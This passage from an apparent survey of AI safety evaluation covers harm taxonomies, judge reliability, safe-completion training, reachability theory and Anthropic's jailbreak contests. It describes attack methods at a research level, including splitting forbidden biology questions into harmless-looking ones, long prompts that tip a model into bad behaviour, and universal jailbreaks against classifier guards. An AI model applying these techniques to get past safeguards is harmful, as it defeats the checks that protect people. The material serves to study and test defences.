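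Merging categories loses detail. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges the twelve MLCommons hazards into seven so that a small classifier has enough training examples of each category. The paper calls the conversion back to twelve lossy because the classifier's label doesn't show which of the merged hazards a flagged completion belongs to.

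### How far the lists disagree

If independent groups kept arriving at the same categories, that would be some evidence that the categories were complete. But *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) compared 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French and found at least ten labelling schemes that were not equivalent. Some only marked text as offensive or not, while others had three grades of hate, eight dimensions of toxicity, ten jailbreak behaviours or twelve hazards.

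To compare them, Onuoha and colleagues mapped every label to one of six categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. They matched labels by definition rather than name and recorded anything that did not fit. They found that neither Hausa nor Swahili had any natively written material on self-harm or sexual content. But the list of categories also had gaps. A set of Swahili tests for agents covered fraud and leaks of private information, which fit none of the six. Hausa prompts about violence against a particular person did not fit either, because the extremism category covers only ideological or communal violence.

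Two lists can also use the same label but define it differently, which is harder to notice. For elections, *AILuminate* tells annotators to look for a disclaimer and ignore whether the information is true. A correct statement of a polling station's opening hours is therefore unacceptable if it has no disclaimer or link to an official source. Llama Guard's definition prohibits only false information about voting, so it would allow that answer but not a false one with a disclaimer. For hate, *AILuminate* accepts responses that demean people for their profession, while *AIR-Bench 2024* counts hate speech about occupation as a risk, so a model that never refuses such requests has a serious gap only under *AIR-Bench 2024*.

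Restating a list of hazards can change what it covers. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a test of Arabic models, adopts the twelve MLCommons hazards and summarises each in a sentence. Its summary of sex-related crimes covers responses "related to" sexual assault or trafficking. Read literally, this includes a factual account of trafficking law, which the original definition allows.

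Li and colleagues tested whether results from different benchmarks agree by running twelve models on four agent benchmarks, which cover harmful requests, prompt injection and breaking rules to meet a target. They compared the four safety rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so there was no sign of agreement. The benchmarks also differ in their scoring and test environments, which may account for some of the disagreement. On this evidence, a model's safety against one risk does not reliably predict its safety against the others, so results from related categories would not make up for a missing one.

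### What changes when the named risk changes

The list also affects the search, because someone has to tell the attackers what to look for. Feffer and colleagues measured this effect by varying only the instructions. They took five real sets of red-teaming instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the university KAIST, the company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three risk domains (harm to people's autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) and at three levels of detail. The broadest instructions named only the domain, the next level named a part of it, such as loss of life, and the narrowest added one specific harm.

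This gave 45 sets of instructions, and the attack model wrote 100 prompts from each for the five targets. Of the attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. A single judge model scored the responses from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Risk domain | Domain only | Part of the domain | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
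| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More detailed instructions lowered the attack success rate for autonomy and physical harm, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions worked best. One target, GLM-5.2, failed in 13.9% of attacks when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general and in about 5% when they were more precise. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggers refusals that vaguer requests avoid.

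They then fitted a statistical model to separate the influences. A typical change of risk domain (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. So the harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the model under test. Results varied with the level of detail and type of instruction in the same way when a proprietary frontier model served as attacker or target.

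The near-tie deserves some caution because three of the five targets are Mistral models and all five have open weights. A more varied group might have made the choice of target look more important. The estimate of spread across domains is also rough, since it is based on only three. Changing the domain changes the attackers' goal as well as their words, so the shift may partly reflect uneven defences in the targets. Either way, someone drawing up a list cannot infer a low success rate for psychological harm from a low rate for physical harm. The success rates do not measure how often attackers accidentally elicited harms outside their assigned domain, which would be the most direct test of what an incomplete list misses.

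### Can a list be exhaustive?

One catch-all category for harmful completions that fit nowhere else is enough to make a list logically exhaustive. HarmBench has "general harm", and *AIR-Bench 2024* has "other unlawful/criminal activities".

But "other" gives a search no specific target. An attack model told to find harms that are not on the list will try whatever it associates with the word "harm", and most of that is probably on the list already. The judge also needs a general definition of harm to recognise a new kind, and the list was meant to avoid relying on one. Vague instructions can still find failures. In the framing experiment, the broadest instructions had the highest overall success rate, at 18.3%, although even they named a domain. But if a search of "other" finds nothing, nobody can tell which harms it tried.

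Xie and colleagues made better use of an "Others" category by treating it as temporary while they drew up SORRY-Bench. GPT-4 sorted items from ten existing datasets into the current topics and put anything that did not fit under "Others". Four of the researchers read those items and added or split topics, then repeated the process until all four agreed that no more changes were necessary. The final 44 topics accommodate the ten datasets, but a harm that none of those datasets contained would never have been put under "Others" for review.

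Few testers look for harms that nobody has foreseen. Yu and colleagues found that the large majority of benchmarks test only predefined risks, 33 search for new examples of known risks, and only two search for unforeseen risks. One of those two used language models to write evaluations, which revealed failures that researchers had not predicted.

Lists also go out of date as models gain new abilities. Code interpreter abuse, for example, makes little sense as a category until models can run code. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) described the first version of the hazard list and warned that it would need frequent updates. Some harms don't fit in a list of single completions. The MLCommons benchmark judges one response at a time, so it leaves out harm that can build up over many conversations even when every response is acceptable.

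A finite, public list of harmful completions can be useful without being complete, because other people can inspect it and add to it. *AIR-Bench 2024* found gaps in HarmBench by comparing one list with another. Outsiders cannot make that comparison with a private collection of prompts. Onuoha and colleagues kept the original labels of every dataset next to their own six categories, so a reader who disagrees with a mapping can redo it.

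Inspection works less well when the lists share a common source. MLCommons compared its first list with 17 others and found similar categories. This suggests that the list is compatible with the others, but it is weak evidence of completeness, since compilers of lists borrow from one another. Llama Guard's categories come from MLCommons, Jailbreak-Zero's policy-based score uses Llama Guard's, and SalamahBench uses the MLCommons hazards directly. A harm that MLCommons overlooked could be missing from all of them. A list compiled from incident reports, or from another country's laws, would be a better check than another revision of the same twelve hazards.

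Extending a list also takes less work than it may appear, because the tester has to search only the new category. The earlier results for the other categories still stand, as long as their definitions and thresholds stay the same. MLCommons can now change what counts as a violation without changing the names of its hazards, so testers should report the versions of both the rules and the list with any coverage figure.

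## Can harm be judged from the completion alone?

A search that starts from harmful completions needs a judge to decide whether each completion belongs in a category. This would be simplest if the decision depended only on the completion, and not on how the request was worded or who the user was. OpenAI has adopted part of this idea in training its models.

### Rewarding the answer instead of the intent

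Refusal training teaches a model which requests to answer and which to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI give an example of how this fails. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model, which had refusal training, answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, although the details would have been equally dangerous in response to either.

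Their alternative, *safe-completion training*, rewards the model for the content of its answer. One reward model gives the answer a safety score s, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

Multiplying the scores prevents a high value of one from making up for a zero in the other. A complete but dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles and suggests a licensed professional might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as safe alternatives, so the model can earn a good reward even when it must not do what the user asked.

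Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in safety training, while those in the production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, four times per prompt. A grading model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and *dual-use*. A dual-use request seems legitimate, but a detailed answer could help someone do harm.

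In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on the other two kinds of prompt. Safe answers also became more helpful, and on malicious prompts they gained more than one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On a set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

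Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts from the same pool. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

These results support judging what an answer contains instead of guessing what the user intends, especially for dual-use requests. They do not show that harm can be judged from the completion alone, because both reward models also take the prompt as input. OpenAI's policy requires a refusal if the user clearly states a harmful purpose, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. For example, a general paragraph about demolition would comply with the policy as an answer to a neutral question, but would violate it if the user had threatened to blow up a building.

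### The same advice for different people

A request is only part of the context that can make a completion harmful. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting for the US National Science Foundation, gives the example of a robot spilling water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

Whether a language model's advice is harmful can depend on who receives it. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading models. A judge model scored each answer twice on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once with a hypothetical profile of a particular user. For highly vulnerable users, such as those with low incomes, chronic illnesses and little support, the typical score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge had the profile. The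 gap remained even when the prompt included up to five facts about the user so that the model could adapt its advice.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) found a similar effect in real conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 5,657 health conversations, the users' earlier chats contained enough information to build a profile. About a quarter of the conversations that a judge model rated low-risk in isolation became high-risk when the model was also given the profile. Only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk. Fitness advice looked fairly safe in isolation, but its high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, the largest increase of any conversation type. Lifting heavy weights, for example, is fine for most adults but dangerous for some people who have had surgery.

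The judge in this study was a language model, not a doctor, and a profile full of illnesses may make such a judge too cautious. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, but the effect is unlikely to be entirely an artefact.

Testers can instead judge a completion together with its context, replacing J(y) with J(c, y), where c is the conversation and any other information the model has about the user. A category might then be "plans for heavy lifting, given to someone who has mentioned recent surgery". This gives testers more to search, since 14 categories and ten types of user make 140 combinations. Some categories don't need this detail. Sexual content about a child is unacceptable whoever reads it, so a tester could judge such completions without a user profile and include profiles only when judging advice.

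### Harmless answers that add up

Even when no single completion would be harmful in any context, a person may be able to piece together forbidden information from several of them. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that testers should measure what an attacker learns as well as what the model writes.

Their measure, *impermissible information leakage*, compares the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after talking to the model. If the confidence is p0 before and p1 after, then

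leakage = p1 × log(p1 / p0)

A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so the logarithm is the same. The factor p1 makes the leakage 100 times larger in the first case, where the attacker ends up almost certain (1.98 compared with 0.0198, using natural logarithms).

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that preventing such leaks makes a model less useful. If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers can leak up to k × ε, plus an amount that depends on how the answers are related. To keep the total low over many questions, a developer must make ε very small, which means withholding useful information from honest users too.

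*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem with 50 multiple-choice biology questions, chosen because safety-trained models refused them and weak open models got them wrong. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly, mainly because it refused. A weak model that did little better than guessing on its own got 50.6% right when it divided the task into harmless-looking questions for GPT-5 and combined the replies. Picking the right option is far from carrying out an attack, and the way the questions were chosen favoured a large gap. Still, a judge that examined GPT-5's replies one at a time could easily have found nothing harmful.

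An obvious response is to judge several completions together. Brown and colleagues tried a version of this by keeping each user's most suspicious prompts and judging them as a group. This raised one detector's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one) from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could still cause many false alarms, and the method works only if the provider can link the queries to one person. For AI agents, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.95 on divided tasks for monitors that judge the agent's actions. However, these monitors were poor at identifying when the harm began.

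A coverage score can include harm spread over several answers if the list has entries for sets of completions, such as "answers that together explain how to do X". Without such entries, even a perfect search of the list gives no information about this harm.

### Answers that look harmful but help nobody

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and count a completion as harmful when it is too vague or too wrong to be useful, though whether this is a mistake depends on what the test measures. Useless instructions for an attack are a failure if the test measures the model's willingness to help, but may not be if it measures whether the model makes an attack more likely.

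Measuring this second kind of harm requires a comparison with what people can already do. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that red-teaming exercises usually end when harmful content appears and rarely check what the attacker could have done with a web search. The comparison matters because Brown and colleagues found that web searches and weak open models were enough to solve most existing safety tests.

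Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring *uplift* as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the AI / performance of people without it

Both groups can use search engines and other ordinary tools. A third condition, in which the AI works alone, shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on its output. If 4% of participants complete a task without the AI and 12% complete it with the AI, U is 3. But U is also 3 if the rates are 0.1% and 0.3%, so the rates should be reported with the ratio. If nobody succeeds without the AI but someone succeeds with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability. With few participants, one lucky success in the AI group could also make U infinite.

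Uplift is impractical as a test for individual completions. A search may produce thousands of completions in an afternoon, while experiments with people can take months. Researchers also cannot ethically ask participants to build a weapon, so they must use safer tasks and show that these predict performance on the dangerous ones. Uplift studies are better used to decide how much detail a policy should forbid, and a judge can then apply that rule quickly. Uplift is also the wrong criterion for some categories, such as hate speech, which can hurt the person who reads it even if anyone could have written it.

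Testers should treat answers obtained through jailbreaks as potentially good enough to matter. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort.

### Eight judges and one set of answers

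Judges disagree about what counts as harmful even when the context is fixed and they are judging single completions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge model.

The team then ran eight evaluators from these papers on the same 1,040 completions, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, produced under the same attack. One researcher labelled every completion by hand and found 48 successful attacks. The table compares the evaluators with those labels. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of each evaluator's flags that matched a human label.

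| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 22% |
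| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 67% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 76% |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 63% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 83% |

The success rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%, and both extremes come from evaluating the same 520 Llama 3 completions. The choice of evaluator can also change which model looks safer. Llama 2 looked more vulnerable under the HarmBench classifier and Llama 3 looked more vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation, while the human labels showed no significant difference.

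The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation. It also reads only the response, and it flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. It needed the request, or at least a better understanding of the response, to avoid those errors. But the GPT-4o judge with a scale and no criteria also saw only the response, and it agreed with the human labels about as well as the HarmBench classifier did.

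One person assigned the labels, so they are a reference point and may be wrong. That person could check whether computer code would work but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Reassuringly, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 completions and rated a much stronger attack as far more successful than this one. Disagreements between evaluators matter most when two models are close or when harmful completions are rare, as they are in a search for rare failures.

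### About 104 flags, four of them real

Suppose that a search produces 10,000 completions, of which five are truly harmful. The judge has a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of harmful completions, and a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag, on average,

5 × 0.80 = 4 harmful completions

9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100 harmless completions

About 100 of the 104 flags are therefore false, even though the judge classifies 99% of all completions correctly. If the model had produced no harmful completions, the judge would still have flagged about 100. That count normally varies by ten or so in either direction, so a tester cannot tell from the number of flags whether the category is reachable.

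Searching makes the judge's false positives a bigger problem. A longer search collects more of them. If the search also uses the judge's score to decide what to try next, it will favour inputs whose harmless completions the judge flags as harmful, so the false positive rate from an ordinary test set no longer applies.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines both effects with 6,642 human-labelled completions. One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and succeeds if the judge flags any of them. This attack had the highest reported success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were correct. People's harm ratings stayed largely flat as the attacks progressed, so further optimisation did not reliably make the completions more harmful.

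On a balanced sample of these completions, automated judges did little better than chance. The sample understates their overall accuracy because the researchers labelled only completions that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out the many easy cases. But flagged completions are the ones a search would present as witnesses. A panel of judges did not solve the problem because the judges often made the same mistakes. On completions that all the other judges got wrong, one judge was right only 17% of the time.

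The study recommends collecting several flagged completions for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first, which helps if a person then reads them. In the example above, someone would need to read 104 completions instead of 10,000 and would probably find all four real ones. They may not need to read all 104, because one genuine witness is enough, and reading in random order gives a 95% chance of finding at least one after 55. A benchmark that reports a percentage can instead correct for the judge's average error rate, but that correction can't confirm that a particular witness is genuine.

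Reviewers need to see the request, the conversation and the written definition of the category. For technical subjects, they also need enough expertise to tell whether an answer would work. Two people who label independently will catch some of each other's mistakes.

Reading the flagged completions does not reveal the harmful ones that the judge missed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled completions. A trained classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, but three general language models caught between 6% and 65%. If a judge catches 6% of harmful completions and its errors are independent, it has a 73% chance of missing all five in the example. A judge whose errors cluster by subject, as the HarmBench classifier's do on misinformation, could miss a whole category of harm.

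Before the search begins, the tester can give the judge known harmful completions from every category and count how many it flags. The tester can then report the judge's sensitivity for each category alongside the search results. This is more practical than reading a random sample of unflagged completions, which would rarely help when so few are harmful.

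## Can every harmful completion be reached, and at what cost?

A model can produce a harmful completion only if it is in the model's *reachable set*, the completions that at least one allowed input produces. Even with a perfect judge, a tester would not know which harmful completions are in this set. If it contains none from a harm category, every search for that category will fail. Several groups have tried to work out mathematically how large the set is. Under their assumptions, it is so large that whether some input produces a given completion is no longer an interesting question.

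### Steering a model with ten tokens

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft, into a desired state. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models, which read and write text in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The state is the text so far, x0. The user adds a control input u, and the model then writes an output y. An output y is reachable from x0 if some u makes the model write it, but the user writing y into the text does not count. In this setup, the model always picks the most likely next token (*greedy decoding*), so each input has exactly one output.

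Nobody can try every input, so Bhargava and colleagues also define a statistical version. Let Rk(x0) be the outputs that are reachable from x0 with at most k tokens of input. For pairs (x0, y) drawn from some dataset, a model is *k-ε controllable* if

Pr[y is not in Rk(x0)] ≤ ε

The 2023 paper "What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" tested three open models, the largest of them Falcon-40b, on passages from Wikipedia. Inputs of up to ten tokens could make the model produce the passage's true next token at least 97% of the time, and the 75 tokens it had rated most likely at least 85% of the time. Some tokens initially among the least likely became the most likely after an input of four tokens or fewer.

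These outputs were single tokens, much shorter than a paragraph of harmful advice. For longer outputs, the number of inputs limits how many can be reached, because greedy decoding produces only one output per input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many eleven-token texts as there are inputs of up to ten tokens, so those inputs can reach at most about one in 50,000 of the texts. This limit offers little protection, because most of the unreachable texts are gibberish and an attacker needs to reach only one of the enormous number of texts in a harm category.

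The *θ-reachable set* in *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) contains only texts with a probability of at least θ, a minimum like the threshold p. The paper calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes that sentence almost certain. A sentence is "meaningful" if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the internet.

A threshold on exact texts is too strict for safety testing. If a model gives each token of a 100-token text a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about 10^-30, even though it may be one of many ways to give the same advice. Soatto and colleagues therefore also work with *meanings*, which they define as sets of sentences treated as equivalent. A harm category is one such set, so the threshold p applies to the whole category.

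Their conclusion that a well-trained chatbot is controllable rests partly on the assumption that every sentence has at least one input that leads to it. They admit that the exhaustive search that could test this assumption is impossible in practice. They also point out that designers can use the same theory to steer a model away from toxic sentences, much as a robot plans a path around obstacles.

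### Making an unlikely behaviour likely

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a stronger result from stronger assumptions. If a model has any chance of showing a bad behaviour, a long enough prompt can make that behaviour likely.

They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

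P = α × P− + (1 − α) × P+

P− is an ill-behaved component of the model, P+ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P− before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. But each sentence of a prompt shifts weight toward the component more likely to have produced it, and the model's continuation reflects the new weights. Suppose that sentences drawn from P− have, on average, a log-probability more than β higher under P− than under P+. A prompt of n such sentences then multiplies the odds of P− by roughly e^(βn) or more, so a long enough prompt can outweigh any α above zero.

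Let γ be a negative number that the average score of P− never exceeds, whatever the prompt. The theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

For the Llama family of models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With log(1/α) = 18, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences are enough even though α is only about one in 66 million. Training that made α a thousand times smaller would add 1.4 sentences.

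Common defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but do not make harmful completions unreachable. If the developer puts fixed instructions before the user's text, the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for P+, so the attacker has to write more. Generating n answers and showing only the best adds (log n)/β sentences to the attacker's prompt, which is less than one sentence for 100 answers if β is 5.

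Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract a real P− from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and drew prompts from the copy. The original model turned disagreeable after about three sentences, close to what their fitted values predicted. The estimated β was about five times larger for this safety-trained model than for one without safety training. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

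The theorem's weak point is its assumption about P−. This component must stay bad after every possible prompt, and each further sentence must keep distinguishing it from P+, which is a stronger requirement than being able to sort texts into good and bad. Wolf and colleagues leave open how well real models fit this description. The theorem also concerns general tendencies, such as rudeness, and not particular facts. A prompt cannot make a model disclose a home address it never learned.

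### Why a standard layer can produce any output

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) need no assumption about good and bad components. They treat a trained network as a function and ask whether it is *surjective*, meaning that at least one input produces each possible output. If it is, safety training has not made any output unreachable.

Some networks fail this test, such as one whose weights are all zero, which gives the same output for every input. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore ask whether a type of network is *almost always surjective*. This means that, for all weights outside a set of measure zero, every output can be produced by some input, except perhaps for a set of outputs that also has measure zero. A set of measure zero is negligibly small, like a single point on a dartboard. Training practically never ends on the exceptional weights, so the result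 holds whatever the data and the training method.

Their main theorem is about a design that most modern language models use in every layer. A layer receives a vector x, which is a list of numbers. *Layer normalisation*, LN, rescales the vector to a standard size, and a *residual connection* adds the original vector back at the end. With *pre-layer normalisation*, the rescaling comes before the layer's main computation f:

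g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

The proof that g is surjective has five steps.

1. However large x is, LN(x) stays within a fixed distance of zero.
2. Since f is continuous, its output on that bounded region never exceeds some length M.
3. Choose any target y. An input produces y if x + f(LN(x)) = y, or equivalently if x = y − f(LN(x)). Call the right-hand side F(x). The task is now to find a point that F leaves unchanged.
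4. F(x) is never longer than the length of y plus M. F therefore maps a ball of radius |y| + M + 1 into itself.
5. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. That point is an input that produces y.

The argument is simpler with single numbers instead of vectors. Let g(x) = x + h(x), where h is continuous and always between −3 and 3, and let the target be 10. Then g(7) is at most 10 and g(13) is at least 10. Since g is continuous, it equals 10 for some x from 7 to 13. In the layer, the residual connection supplies the x term, and normalisation keeps the h(x) term too small to cancel large changes in x, so the output can reach any target.

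This argument works for every setting of the weights. A chain of surjective functions is also surjective, so a stack of these layers is too. Other building blocks behave differently, including *attention*, which combines information from different positions in the text.

| Building block | Almost always surjective? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any continuous layer with pre-layer normalisation and a residual connection | Yes | The fixed-point argument |
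| Linear attention (the "Retention" type) | Yes | Outputs grow without limit as inputs do, and reversing an input's sign reverses the output's |
| Standard attention by itself | No | For many weight settings, keeping the first output small also limits the size of the second |
| Two-layer network by itself, with the common ReLU or GeLU activation | No | If all the final weights feeding one output are positive, that output has a minimum |
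| Layer with normalisation at the end | Not over the whole space | Normalisation confines the outputs to a surface of fixed size |

A block without this property is not necessarily safe. As Jiang and Haghtalab note, the outputs that it cannot produce may all be harmless.

### From vectors to typed prompts

The theorem assumes that an attacker can feed the network any vector at every position. A user can only enter tokens, each of which maps to one fixed vector, so the input that produces y may lie between the available vectors.

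Chatbots also write one token at a time and read back what they have written. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails in a simple version of this process, in which the network's output vector becomes its next input. Each layer can move a vector only a limited distance, so the second output must lie within some distance C of the first, and no input can produce a pair that is farther apart. Their abstract's claim that GPT-style models have an input for arbitrary outputs holds only for someone who sets the network's input vectors directly. They acknowledge that the theorems do not directly cover attacks through prompts.

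Reachability can mean little when inputs are unrestricted. Jiang and Haghtalab chose 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles and 25 strings of random words, then searched for input vectors that would make GPT-2, a model from 2019, output each one. They succeeded with all 45, at about ten seconds per token. GPT-2 had not learned any of these texts, so the information came from the input vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore warn against treating an output as proof that a model has memorised a copyrighted text, especially when the input is unusual.

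They also make clear that an input can exist without being findable. Computing it could be intractable in the worst case, but that doesn't protect anyone if attackers need to succeed only sometimes. Their method also requires the attacker to know y in advance, much like asking a chatbot to repeat a text. Someone who can already write out the instructions for a weapon learns nothing from having a chatbot copy them. This requirement is less of an obstacle with robots, because an attacker who knows which movement would injure someone still needs the robot to perform it. Attackers who know only the harmless opening of an answer may also force the model to begin with it and let the model generate the rest.

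### Limits that make the answer informative

If a model will repeat what users give it, a tester can reach most categories of harmful text in a minute. We therefore learn almost nothing about the model from answering "yes" to this section's question, and we can't expect to answer "no". The question becomes useful once the tester sets limits on the inputs, the probability of the output and the effort spent finding it.

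The most important limit on inputs is that they should not contain the harmful content. A home address that the tester typed into the prompt should not count as a disclosure. Harder cases need to be settled in the category definitions, since a hateful slogan can hurt its readers even if the tester wrote it first. Limiting prompt length is less promising. Wolf and colleagues mention it as a possible guardrail, but by their estimates the limit would have to be shorter than five sentences.

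The threshold p is the limit on probability. A prompt that yields a harmful completion once in a million attempts matters to someone who can automate the attempts, but hardly at all to someone typing by hand.

Effort, measured in hours, queries or money, is the most realistic limit, because real attackers give up or run out of funds. It also shows how hard a harmful answer is to get, rather than only whether a model can produce it. Two models may both be able to produce a harmful answer, but one may take ten minutes of work and the other a month.

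### Ten forbidden answers and any input

The best-documented test of this kind is a contest that Anthropic ran to try out a defence for its Claude models. One classifier checks what the user writes, another checks what the model writes, and the system blocks whatever they flag. The contest therefore tested the whole guarded system, which may have a smaller reachable set than the model alone. Jiang and Haghtalab take their theorem as further evidence that safety training is not enough without such filters.

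*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants could use any inputs they liked to get a model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organizers invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part over two months, and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that obtains answers to all ten questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points for detail as the average answer from a model without safeguards.

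None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail instead of half, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six even with all their reports combined. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or only about 26 hours per active participant. The estimate relies partly on participants' own accounts of their hours, which may be too high.

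By the half-detail standard, however, participants reached all ten forbidden answers. The most resistant question had four successful reports, and the easiest had more than 30. A tester who counted categories with at least one success would therefore report ten out of ten. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected to the choice of goal on his weblog, arguing that a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps.

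Sharma and colleagues chose the goal because they expect a novice to need correct help with nearly every step of a long process. If a process has ten independent steps, all necessary, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a usable answer for each, the chance of completing it is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This argument is fair for weapons, though attackers who pool their methods would do better. It does not apply to harms that take a single answer. Some of the ten answers may also be wrongly counted as usable. Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, and Sharma and colleagues think the answers in those reports were much less useful than the scores suggest.

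The guarded system achieved this result partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no company could accept in a product. A system that refuses everything has no reachable harmful completions, so any figure for effort should be reported with the refusal rate.

A public challenge followed in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 conversations with the system. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another of the four methods borderline universal, partly because its user had to supply parts of an answer to pass the last question. The rule against inputs that contain the answer is evidently hard to apply.

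The two totals do not show that the second system was weaker, because the questions and conditions differed. In the public challenge, an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but it could repair a live system after the first signs of trouble.

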